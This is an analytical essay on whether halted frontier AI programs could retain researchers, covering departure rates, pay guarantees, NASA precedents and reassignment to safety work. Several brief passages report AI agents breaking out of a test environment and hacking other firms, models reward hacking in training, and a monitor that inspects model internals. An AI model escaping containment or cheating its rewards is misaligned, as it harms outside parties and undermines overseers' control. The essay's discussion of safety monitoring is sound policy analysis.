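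Other researchers leave to found companies. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years, along with three other senior researchers, to start Discovery Loop. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. People this well known can leave even if no rival has a suitable job for them.

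### How many people leave

Famous departures make turnover look faster than it is. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from a venture capital firm that tracks careers, gives the share of recruits still at each company after two years. Assuming a constant rate, 0.9% to 1.8% left each month, depending on the company. The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

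Two firms have also compared hiring with departures. A summary by OODA Loop gives SignalFire's ratios. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British company, used public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Equivalent monthly departure rate | Hires per leaver (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
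|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.9% | 2.7 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.0% | 1.2 (Google) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 1.7% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 1.8% | 2.1 | 3 |

Zeki's DeepMind ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, and the other ratios are for 2025. SignalFire's and Zeki's figures for Anthropic differ widely, perhaps because SignalFire counted engineers while Zeki also counted research scientists.

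A high ratio partly reflects growth, since a company that doubles every year makes many hires for each person who leaves. Zeki also estimated that research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Together, the ratios and growth rates imply that very roughly 4% of Anthropic's staff and 14% of OpenAI's left each year, though the growth rates cover several years and the ratios only one. SignalFire's retention figures imply about 11% and 18%. These estimates are much closer together than the ratios.

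For comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%, or 0.8% a month if that is a yearly figure. Even the AlphaFold team, which Nolan described as suffering heavy losses, had a similar rate. Thirteen of the 29 people credited on its main paper, published in 2021, have left DeepMind, which is about 1% a month over five years.

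So a departure rate of 1% to 2% a month seems a reasonable baseline for a laboratory that is still doing its main work. Where people go is more worrying. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), whereas about half of the Super Collider's physicists left physics altogether.

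### What researchers want besides money

Top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what their employer builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. They also consider whether a company is likely to lead the field and whether they trust its leaders to use that position responsibly. A halt would probably affect all of these, since nobody could try a new training method at full scale while large training runs were forbidden.

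DeepMind never stopped work, but its recent history gives a partial idea of how researchers might respond to a pause. In 2023 it hired about twelve people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. Over that period Google shifted the laboratory towards its Gemini models and products, and DeepMind put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

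Current and former staff also mentioned low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. By August 2026 Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Rivals were also bidding harder for staff, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed to departures. But staff at a laboratory that stopped alone would know that it was falling behind much faster than Google did.

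### If only one program stops

In the earlier invented example, suppose a researcher has an outside offer worth $1 million and moving costs of $100,000. Leaving is worth $900,000, while staying is worth $700,000 plus $400,000 times the chance of a restart. The researcher therefore stays if that chance is above 50%.

A unilateral halt leaves that offer in place and may lead rivals to raise it, because they know whom to call and when. It also makes the restart worth less, since the program would resume some months behind its competitors. A researcher who wanted to work at the frontier might then value returning at only 200 instead of 400. The condition for staying becomes 700 + 200p > 900, and even a certain restart would only match the outside offer.

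At least one company has carried out a short unilateral halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI paused some of its model training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other firms. The company disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A pause of a few weeks gives staff little reason to look for another job, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a year-long pause.

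### If one country stops

If all the laboratories in the United States stopped, most of the employers in the table above would have no capabilities research to offer, but foreign laboratories would remain. Mistral, in France, has already gained from DeepMind's shrinking share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Zeki found ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI growing in Asia. The European laboratory due to open in 2027 might also recruit.

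Suppose a foreign laboratory makes the same offer of 1,000, but moving abroad costs the researcher 300 instead of 100. The researcher then stays if 700 + 400p > 700, so any chance of a restart is enough. But moving might cost only 50 for someone returning to their home country, and p would then have to exceed 62.5%. Many people could be in this position. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal for a work stoppage, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India.

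The effect also depends heavily on which country stops. If France or South Korea halted, all the leading American companies would still be hiring, possibly from offices in Paris or Seoul. For staff at a state-backed program in either country, a national halt would feel almost the same as a unilateral one.

Start-ups would be harder to classify. A law might stop only training runs above a certain size, which would let small companies test new methods with modest computing power. A researcher could leave a halted program, work on such methods legally and sell the results to anyone still training large models abroad.

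The American government's main objection to a national halt is that China would not halt too. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If the government also believed that its researchers were leaving for China, it would have even less reason to continue a halt.

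### If the main rivals stop together

In a coordinated international halt, researchers could not lawfully do frontier capabilities research anywhere. They could instead work in finance, at universities, in ordinary software jobs or at companies that build products on existing models. These jobs exist, and SignalFire found that engineering hiring was 11% below its 2019 level at large technology companies and 7% above it at early-stage start-ups. But few of these jobs would pay what frontier laboratories pay to hire researchers from each other.

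If the best of these offers is worth 750 and moving costs 100, leaving is worth 650 and staying is worth 700 + 400p, so the researcher stays even with no hope of a restart, but by a margin of only 50. If the interim work is worth nothing to the researcher instead of 100, staying is worth 600 + 400p, and p must exceed 12.5% for the researcher to stay. A long halt could still push people out of the field, as the Super Collider's cancellation did, though their departure would not help a competitor catch up.

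All this assumes that the rivals have stopped. A country that secretly kept training frontier models would have strong reasons to recruit, and for some researchers it would be the only place left to do the work they care about most.

The table below applies guessed departure rates to a program of 1,000 researchers in each of the three cases. In 1968, when layoffs threatened NASA's Marshall centre, scientists and engineers left at more than twice the usual rate. The rate for a unilateral halt is therefore double Meta's 1.8%, or nearly 4% a month. The coordinated case uses 1%, assuming that being unable to join a rival would roughly offset the effect of boredom and doubt.

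| Type of halt | Assumed monthly departure rate | Researchers left after 12 months | Researchers left after 24 months | Leavers who join an active frontier rival in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 4% | 613 | 375 | 232 (60% of leavers) |
| One country | 2% | 785 | 616 | 32 (15% of leavers) |
| Coordinated | 1% | 886 | 786 | None, if all observe it |

The 60% comes from people who recently left DeepMind, and the 15% is another guess. Different assumptions would change every number, but the last column varies far more between cases than the others do. Over the first year, the program loses about three and a half times as many people in a unilateral halt as in a coordinated one, and more than 200 of them go to laboratories that are still training.

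### What a leaver carries without documents

Axios wrote in June 2026 that the most sought-after researchers bring more than what is in their papers or code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. This is a journalist's summary, and there seems to be no study measuring how much time a frontier laboratory saves by hiring someone from a rival.

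Suppose a laboratory has four plausible ways to fix a training problem, only one of which works, and each takes a month of computing to test. Testing them in random order would take two and a half months on average. A recruit who remembers from a previous job which one worked would cut that to one month, without having copied any files. Knowing what failed is probably just as valuable, since companies seldom publish their failures.

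Competitors may learn some information before anyone changes jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Whatever the court decides, a job interview is an obvious opportunity to learn what a competitor is working on.

One well-informed person may be enough to pass on a result like this, so a program could keep 95% of its researchers and still lose many of its secrets. The skill of carrying out a large project is harder for one person to transfer, but researchers often move in groups. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that more of DeepMind's research-minded staff were setting up their own companies and bringing friends with them.

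Knowledge of recent results also goes out of date. A commenter on the work stoppage proposal expected less trustworthy laboratories to trail the leaders by only two to five months. If that is roughly right, rivals would soon discover much of what a halted program's researchers knew when work stopped. Researchers who plan to leave would therefore get their best offers early in the halt, so departures may be heaviest then, before managers have decided what everyone will do.

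### What staff have asked for

Many AI researchers want the field to be able to slow down. By September 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released that July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

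*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with LinkedIn's staff counts soon after the letter's release. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The share among researchers may be much higher, since those counts presumably include sales and office staff. People who didn't sign also did not necessarily disagree with the letter.

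The signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and they held different views on stopping. One, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Another OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Signing the statement is also weak evidence of how someone would behave in a unilateral halt. The statement describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally." A signer might want every laboratory to slow down, but prefer that none does over their own stopping alone. If their employer then stopped alone, they could leave for a competitor without having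 changed their mind.

Signing also required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were publicly agreeing with management. Waiting through a halt, by contrast, could mean giving up a better job and a year or more of the work a researcher does best.

### Resignations and a proposed work stoppage

Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving the company. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives," as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop*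 (2026), though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems. Both work on safety, so they could reasonably think they do more good by staying. Their choice also shows that people can fear the technology and still work for a company that builds it.

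A halt might have kept Coxon, who argued that preventing a global race could eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to CTech. A program that stopped would lose some people who want to continue, but it might keep others who were close to leaving because it hadn't stopped. Nobody knows how large that second group is. Few people have publicly resigned over safety so far, but others may have left quietly or decided not to join.

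*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying laboratory staff and then, if enough are interested, collecting conditional pledges. Each person would agree to stop capabilities research for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory made the same promise. Names would stay secret until the condition was met. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

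The condition addresses the main weakness of a unilateral halt, because nobody has to stop until people at rival laboratories do too. But the author lists serious obstacles. Staff who walk out could lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers at Chinese laboratories might face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond dismissal. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up.

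### The threat to move to Microsoft

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly a group can threaten to leave. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. According to Gulf News, early reports the following Monday were that as many as 500 of the 770 employees had signed a letter of protest. That evening, Jones reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) that more than 700 had signed. By the end of the day the number had reached 747, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

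Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that OpenAI employees had signed a letter saying they "may choose to resign" and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. At Microsoft they could have kept working together, with the computers they needed, so moving as a group would have removed most of the usual drawbacks of leaving. Altman returned within days, and nobody found out how many would have left.

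Probably not all of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave would have done so. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," in a Business Insider report quoted by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) considered that sale almost certain to fall through unless Altman came back. Once most colleagues had signed the letter, few people would have wanted Altman to return and find their names missing.

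The dispute at OpenAI was about who ran the company, not whether to stop training. Still, a unilateral halt would create similar conditions if it threatened people's money and plans while a rich competitor offered to hire the whole team. The staff might not even need to leave, since a credible threat to do so could persuade managers to end the halt. A government could more easily refuse to give way than OpenAI's board could, but the staff might then actually leave. In a coordinated halt, no other company could offer them the same work.

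### If AI does more of the research

AI systems do a growing share of the work researchers would leave behind. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". If this continues, a halted program might be able to restart with far fewer of its old staff.

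The job market has not yet followed. SignalFire concluded in 2026 that AI tools were making engineers more valuable, although hiring of new graduates at large technology companies had fallen about 65% since 2019. Axios similarly observed that companies trying to automate research still value the few people who can direct it very highly. Automation seems to have made experienced people more expensive to hire while reducing the need for beginners. This makes it harder for a program to keep its senior staff, and over a longer halt it would also leave fewer trained people to replace them.

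Some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited time. Suppose a researcher thinks the premium will last another 18 months. Waiting through a one-year unilateral halt would use up two thirds of that time, and by the restart AI might be doing much of the researcher's old job. In the earlier inequality, the outside offer is high now and the value of returning is low, so the researcher has an incentive to leave at once.

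A coordinated halt would weaken this incentive. If the agreement covers the automation of AI research, the systems that might replace these researchers would stop improving too, so the researchers' skills should still be fairly scarce when the halt ends.

Staff who want a slowdown have a reason to act soon. Thezvi warned that AI employees will probably lose leverage over time and urged them to organise while they still have it. A walkout would slow a company very little if it could replace those staff with software. The writer who proposed a work stoppage thought laboratories still needed their researchers, but agreed with a commenter that researchers may not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

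## Could guaranteed pay keep them?

Money could outweigh some of these reasons to leave. The researcher in the earlier invented example would stay for an extra $200,000 even with no chance of a restart, as long as the rival's offer remained $1 million. A program can pay that sum as salary, as a bonus or in exchange for shares. The form of payment affects how long people stay and what they do while they wait.

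| Method | Who pays | When staff get the money | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued salary | The employer, or the government that ordered the halt | Every month | Not resigning this month |
| Retention bonus | The employer or the government, sometimes through a contractor | On a set date, or when a set event happens | Staying until then |
| Paid leave with a right to return | The employer or the government | Every month | Not resigning, and returning if the employer holds some pay back |
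| Share buyback | The company | At the sale | Past work, unless the company adds a condition |
| Cash in place of shares | The company | On paydays, or on the shares' old schedule | Staying until each payment |

### Salary, bonuses and leave

In 2006, NASA had to keep paying employees for whom it had too little work, because a recent law barred layoffs before 16 March 2007. NASA believed the surplus was equivalent to about 1,000 full-time employees out of nearly 17,000, according to the House Science Committee's *The NASA Workforce* (2006), but NASA's largest union doubted that figure. Few of these employees were completely idle, since most worked on several projects and had only part of their time free.

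A salary guarantee deals with the missing pay that drove junior staff out of frozen laboratories. It does less to keep people who get a better offer, because someone who resigns gives up only the pay for months not yet worked. NASA was also paying people to leave at the time, and about 950 had accepted buyouts or early retirement since 2004. The committee asked whether the most skilled employees were taking the money, since they could most easily find other jobs.

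A bonus gives people the strongest reason to stay just before it vests, or becomes theirs to keep. Suppose a program promises $500,000 to everyone who stays for 12 months. A researcher who resigns in month 11 loses the whole sum, but that deterrent is gone once the bonus vests, so many could leave at once if the halt lasts longer than a year. Quarterly instalments of $125,000 would avoid this, but a rival would then need to compensate a recruit for only one instalment at a time. A program that doesn't know how long its halt will last should probably pay part of the bonus in instalments and the rest some months after training restarts.

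Paid leave suits people who would hate the interim work. They could teach, study or rest while the employer held their jobs open. But the program would pay full salaries for no work, and it might not learn who intends to return until it calls them back. American agencies also paid people who weren't working in 2025, when employees who had agreed to resign stayed on the payroll for months. Holding back some of the pay until a person returns would help. Skills would still fade, and without some restriction on outside work, a researcher could spend the leave preparing to join a competitor.

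### Why a company might never pause

Pay guarantees could affect whether a laboratory pauses as well as what happens afterwards. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that managers who expect to lose their best researchers have a reason never to pause, and that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash as large as the one over Sam Altman's dismissal. Even if managers did pause, some staff might continue capabilities research in breach of it. Those who left would help more laboratories reach dangerous capabilities, and any of those laboratories might fail to pause.

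Besides early notice, other projects and paid leave, the essay recommends praising people who make small sacrifices for safety and seeking matching commitments from other companies.

Early warning without pay terms could backfire, as the resignations at NASA's Marshall centre in 1968 suggest. A year's notice of an AI pause would give rivals a year to recruit. Notice would probably work better if managers announced the pay terms at the same time, so that staff could compare a definite sum with any outside offer.

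One commenter on the essay objected that a company that pauses gives up its lead, and called it "risky and ultimately defeatist" to spend its reserves on paying people not to advance AI. This is a serious objection to a unilateral halt, but a much weaker one to a coordinated halt, because rivals are not catching up.

The essay assumed that the main companies had "basically no plans" for a pause. Another commenter, who apparently worked at Anthropic, replied that the company had discussed what it would do and had made a written commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its intended safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training, or delay a model's release for a long time, while it put security and other safeguards in place. Its partners would keep access to the models they already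 had.

That access would presumably have kept some revenue coming in. But the commitment addressed only how the company would survive a pause, not what staff would be paid or what work they would do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The company can still choose to pause, and it delayed a training run that November, but its researchers now have less reason to count on terms agreed in advance.

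### What happens to shares

A salary guarantee would not protect researchers from their shares losing value during a pause. One commenter on the forum essay raised this risk and recommended paying people mainly in money that would hold its value. Another suggested that companies buy back shares their employees already own.

Anthropic's share price provides a first test. On 30 November 2026, in the month its shares began trading, the company said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not think a short delay would cost the company much. They may not have liked the delay itself, since other news could have raised the price. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat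 encryption, which the company has not confirmed. In announcing the delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for rules that would slow its competitors.

A long halt could lower a company's value much more than a short one. Suppose investors think half of a company's value comes from models it already sells and half from future ones, and that they discount future profits by 15% a year. Postponing the profits from future models by six weeks lowers the company's value by less than 1%, which good news could easily hide. Postponing them by two years lowers it by 12%. If rivals keep training during those two years and take half of the future sales, the value falls by about 31%.

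A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares would lose about $240,000 in the second case and $620,000 in the third. The larger loss would more than cancel a $500,000 bonus. Even that is probably too low an estimate for a unilateral halt, because rivals' newer models would also take customers from the company's existing models. Anthropic said it might extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so investors may still have to price in a longer delay.

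Buying back shares would protect employees from this loss but would do little to keep them. They keep their vested shares even if they leave, and someone who has just sold them may find it easier to go. A buyback could still make a pause easier to sustain, because people who have already sold have less reason to press for an early restart. OpenAI's staff had a large share sale at stake when they threatened to leave in 2023.

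Unvested shares keep people from leaving, so a company would do better to convert those. It could replace the researcher's $2 million with eight quarterly payments of $250,000, based on the share price before the halt. Leaving would then cost the researcher as much as before, but the risk of a falling share price would pass to the company. For 1,000 such employees, it would owe $2 billion in cash over two years, during which it could not sell a new frontier model. A large company with steady sales might manage that, but a start-up probably couldn't.

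### Bonuses at the end of the Space Shuttle

The last years of NASA's Space Shuttle program are the closest thing to a large trial of retention bonuses. In January 2004 President Bush told NASA to finish building the International Space Station and then retire the Shuttle by 2010. NASA needed experienced people to keep flying it safely until the last mission, after which thousands of them would lose their jobs.

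The problem was worst at United Space Alliance, the main contractor for Shuttle operations, because the company existed only to do that work. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2005), its managers told Congress's auditors that people might leave or make more mistakes if they saw no career beyond the last flight. The managers also said they would need money above their normal funding to pay retention bonuses, and the auditors doubted the federal budget could supply it. Aviation Week's *Alternatives to bonuses mulled to retain shuttle workers* reported that NASA looked for other ways to keep people, although bonuses were standard when a program was ending.

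In June 2008, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, described two payments for United Space Alliance employees, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Preparing for the Workforce Transition at Kennedy Space Center* (2012). Those the company laid off would get 4 to 26 weeks' pay as severance, depending on length of service. Those with critical or essential skills would get a "completion bonus" of another 15 to 26 weeks' pay, so a long-serving specialist could leave with a full year's salary. More than 6,000 people met the skills test, 4,000 of them at Kennedy Space Center. The company had employed 10,400 people in March 2007, according to SpaceRef's *Statement of Michael McCulley* (2007), so well over half the workforce qualified.

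NASA also paid for retention plans at two manufacturers. SpaceNews reported that it added $39.5 million to Lockheed Martin's contract to keep the people who built the Shuttle's external fuel tanks, when the company still had to deliver 11 of the 18 tanks on order. Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne received $16.8 million to keep the people who built the main engines. Both contracts ran until the end of September 2010.

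The completion bonus cost little by the program's standards. Kennedy's workers earned an average of $75,000 a year, according to Physics Today's *Economic impact of retiring the space shuttles* (2010). At that salary, the bonus was worth between $21,600 and $37,500 per person, or $130 million to $225 million in total if all 6,000 people received it. Program managers estimated that keeping the Shuttle going after September 2010 would cost about $200 million a month, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Progress on Retiring the Space Shuttle Program* (2010). If the bonus prevented staff shortages from delaying the last flight by a month or so, it roughly paid for itself.

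### Did the Shuttle bonuses work?

Nobody seems to have published resignation rates from before and after the bonus, so the evidence comes from headcounts and surveys. United Space Alliance had 8,100 employees in July 2010, when it sent out 1,394 layoff notices, according to *More Than 1,300 Space Shuttle Workers Get Layoff Notices*. Its workforce had shrunk by about 0.6% a month since March 2007. Some of this was deliberate, because the Shuttle's main contractors had begun cutting staff in February 2009. Unless the company was also hiring many people, resignations must have averaged less than 0.6% a month, well below the 1% to 2% that is normal at AI companies.

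The later decline was much faster. United Space Alliance's *USA Announces End-of-Program Workforce Reduction* put the workforce at about 5,600 in the spring of 2011, with two flights left. The notices from the previous July account for 1,394 of the 2,500 departures. The other 1,100 or so left through further layoffs, resignations or both. The company planned to cut another 2,600 to 2,800 after the last flight, which took place in July 2011.

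Surveys are also encouraging, within limits. In 2007, before the bonus, 65% of the civil servants who answered a NASA survey said they would stay until the end of the program, according to NASA's *Workforce Transition Strategy* (2008). Response rates ranged from 34% to 44% across centres. The figure was 70% in NASA (2009), which the agency considered enough to fly the remaining missions safely. The rise does not show that bonuses worked, because the first survey left out contractors' employees, for whom United Space Alliance had designed its bonus. NASA could also accept losing 30% of its people because the program was shrinking anyway, which would not be true of a program meant to restart.

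The weak job market probably did much to keep workers at Kennedy. The United States was in or recovering from a deep recession for most of this period, and Kennedy's workers earned far more than the $47,000 average outside the centre. A few months' pay could persuade such a worker to wait, much as $500 grants had kept Soviet scientists in research when they had little other income. A frontier AI researcher with several employers competing to hire them would need far more to wait.

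United Space Alliance also paid its bonus when it laid staff off. This rewarded people for staying until the company no longer needed them, whereas a halted program wants them available when work resumes. Researchers in an AI program that copied this bonus would receive it if the halt became a cancellation, but would get nothing if work resumed. That would reassure people who feared a cancellation, but the program would need a second payment to bring them back to work.

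One clear advantage of linking the bonus to an event was that it still worked when the schedule slipped. Griffin told the senators that a planned end date was much easier for the workforce than a "floating end date", but NASA ended up with a floating one. A consultant calculated in September 2009 that the chance of finishing the remaining flights within a year was 5% to 15%, and the last flight came almost ten months after the planned retirement date. Staff whose bonus depended on being laid off still had a reason to stay through the delay. If the bonus had vested in September 2010, they could have collected it and left before the remaining flights were finished.

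### What each extra person costs

Even a bonus that works well can be expensive, because a program also has to pay the people who would have stayed without it. Suppose a program has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 would stay through a halt anyway and 850 would stay for a $500,000 bonus. It pays 850 people a total of $425 million and keeps 250 more than it would have otherwise. Each extra person therefore costs $1.7 million. In general,

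cost per extra person = B × S₁ / (S₁ − S₀)

where B is the bonus, S₁ is the number who stay with it and S₀ the number who would stay without it.

The figure of 600 is close to the 613 people remaining after a year in the earlier example of a unilateral halt. In the coordinated example, 886 would stay without any bonus. If a $500,000 bonus for everyone who stayed raised that to 950, the program would spend $475 million to keep 64 more people, or $7.4 million for each. General bonuses therefore give the worst value for money in a coordinated halt, where most people have nowhere better to go.

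Choosing recipients carefully would save money. If the program offered the bonus to only 200 hard-to-replace specialists, and this raised the number who stayed from 80 to 160, it would spend $80 million, or $1 million for each extra specialist. United Space Alliance's list of 6,000 critical employees suggests that managers may find it hard to keep such a group small. People left off the list may also conclude that the program can do without them.

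A flat bonus also tends to keep the wrong people, because it sways someone whose outside offer is better by a few hundred thousand dollars but not someone with an offer worth tens of millions. The 150 who leave despite the bonus are therefore likely to include many of those the program most wanted to keep. A rival that valued a recruit highly enough could also reimburse them for the lost bonus.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a bonus would weaken a company's reluctance to pause. Suppose managers think each departure would cost the company $2 million. Without a bonus, 400 people leave and the company loses $800 million. With one, 150 leave, which costs $300 million, and the bonus costs another $425 million. The total of $725 million is only a little lower, so the managers would be almost as reluctant to pause as before. If a government paid the bonus, the company's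 loss would fall to $300 million, which might well change the managers' decision.

### Could a state keep its promise?

A government has more money than any AI company, but its pay rules may stop it from offering enough. US federal agencies can normally pay a retention incentive of up to 25% of an employee's basic pay, or 50% with special approval for a critical need, according to the National Finance Center's *Processing, Paying, or Terminating an Individual Retention Incentive*. A mid-level specialist described in the US Office of Personnel Management's *Retention Incentive Payment and Termination Calculations* earned about $94,500 a year in Washington in 2017. The largest possible incentive for that person was therefore about $47,000 a year, less than a tenth of the bonus in the example above.

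NASA had wider pay powers than most agencies but seldom used them. A 2004 law let it offer larger recruitment and retention bonuses. The House Science Committee noted that in fiscal 2005 NASA hired 324 people but awarded only 35 recruitment bonuses under that law. The union complained that senior executives got more than their share of the bonuses. Under the *2018 US Code*, NASA employees get written notice of a change to a retention bonus, and then keep earning the bonus only until the end of that pay period. Someone weighing a rival's offer could reasonably want a firmer promise.

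Yearly budgets are a larger problem. Griffin told the senators that NASA's contract awards and pace of work depended on stable funding, and that it had received far less money than it had been promised five years earlier. NASA's main offer to the people it wanted to keep was a place on Constellation, the Moon program due to follow the Shuttle. The staff surveyed in 2007 already worried about Constellation's funding. In February 2010, with Shuttle flights still to come, the president proposed cancelling Constellation. NASA had no power to guarantee that next job to anyone who had stayed mainly for it.

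A company can also weaken its promises. In October 2010, before the last Shuttle missions had flown, United Space Alliance told its employees it was changing their retirement plans to control costs (United Space Alliance, 2010). A pay guarantee for AI researchers would need to cover pensions, health insurance and any other large part of their compensation, or managers could maintain salaries as promised while cutting the rest.

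A legislature could make its promise more believable by setting the money aside before the halt begins. Congress did something similar for the Super Collider when it provided $640 million at once, though only to close the project down. A legislature planning a halt could give an independent trustee two years of salaries and bonuses, with written rules on when to pay staff, so that their pay would no longer depend on next year's budget vote. A later legislature might still try to take the money back, but if staff had contracts with the trustee, they could go to court.

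The government could avoid the federal caps by paying through a company, as NASA did when it funded the retention plans at Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne. NASA later paid United Space Alliance $49.4 million to maintain launch facilities at Kennedy until September 2012 so that future programs could use them, according to *NASA Modifies Contract To Continue Ground Operations Work*. So a government can pay to keep a capability it isn't using, at least when the team is small and a successor program is expected.

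South Korea may set up its frontier project as a special purpose company, and Europe's laboratory is a non-profit with private partners, so both might have more freedom over pay than a government department. But keeping 1,000 researchers for two years at the invented salary of $300,000 would cost $600 million before any bonus, roughly half of the European laboratory's initial funding. It would be hard to persuade seven governments to set that much aside before the laboratory had trained its first model.

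## Could reassignment to safety research keep them?

Guaranteed pay doesn't relieve boredom, so a halted program also needs to offer work that people will stay for. Safety research is the obvious candidate, since the usual reason for an AI pause is that safety has fallen behind. In the earlier invented example, the researcher valued the interim work at $100,000 over two years and would stay if the chance of a restart was above 50%. That threshold would fall to 12.5% if safety research were worth $250,000 to the researcher, and rise to 75% if it were worth nothing.

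### Which skills carry over

Most of the people who train and run frontier models could find safety work fairly close to their own. Some work on training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Other engineers run the trained models, which is called inference, and maintain the computing clusters.

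| Staff | Closest safety work | What carries over | What they would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineers | Filtering dangerous material out of training data; training small models for experiments | Running and debugging training jobs | Choosing experiments when no single score measures success |
| Reinforcement learning researchers | Rewards that discourage cheating; training for honesty | Knowing how rewards produce unwanted behaviour | Finding faults that the rewards do not reveal |
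| Inference and infrastructure engineers | Running monitors on models; isolating experiments from the internet | Making large systems fast and reliable | Treating the model itself as a possible attacker |
| Data staff | Building safety tests; labelling examples of misuse | Collecting and cleaning data | Judging what counts as dangerous |
| Security staff | Protecting model weights; testing the isolation | Nearly everything | How AI agents differ from human intruders |

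The table is a judgement based on the kinds of work OpenAI and Anthropic needed in 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how well people in these jobs perform after moving to safety research.

Reinforcement learning researchers could probably move to safety research most easily. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies traced their 2026 security incidents partly to the environments in which models learn by trial and error. People who build these environments will have seen plenty of reward hacking, in which a model discovers that cheating earns the reward. In safety research, they would use familiar tools for a different purpose and stay in practice.

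Inference engineers could also be useful quickly. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. The company estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Halving that is an ordinary engineering problem, and it would make thorough monitoring much more practical.

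Pretraining engineers would lose the most practice. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Many of the faults that occur in a run that size will not appear in a run on a few hundred processors. After two years of small experiments, these engineers might be like the weapons designers under Stockpile Stewardship, who had plenty of related work but little practice designing anything new.

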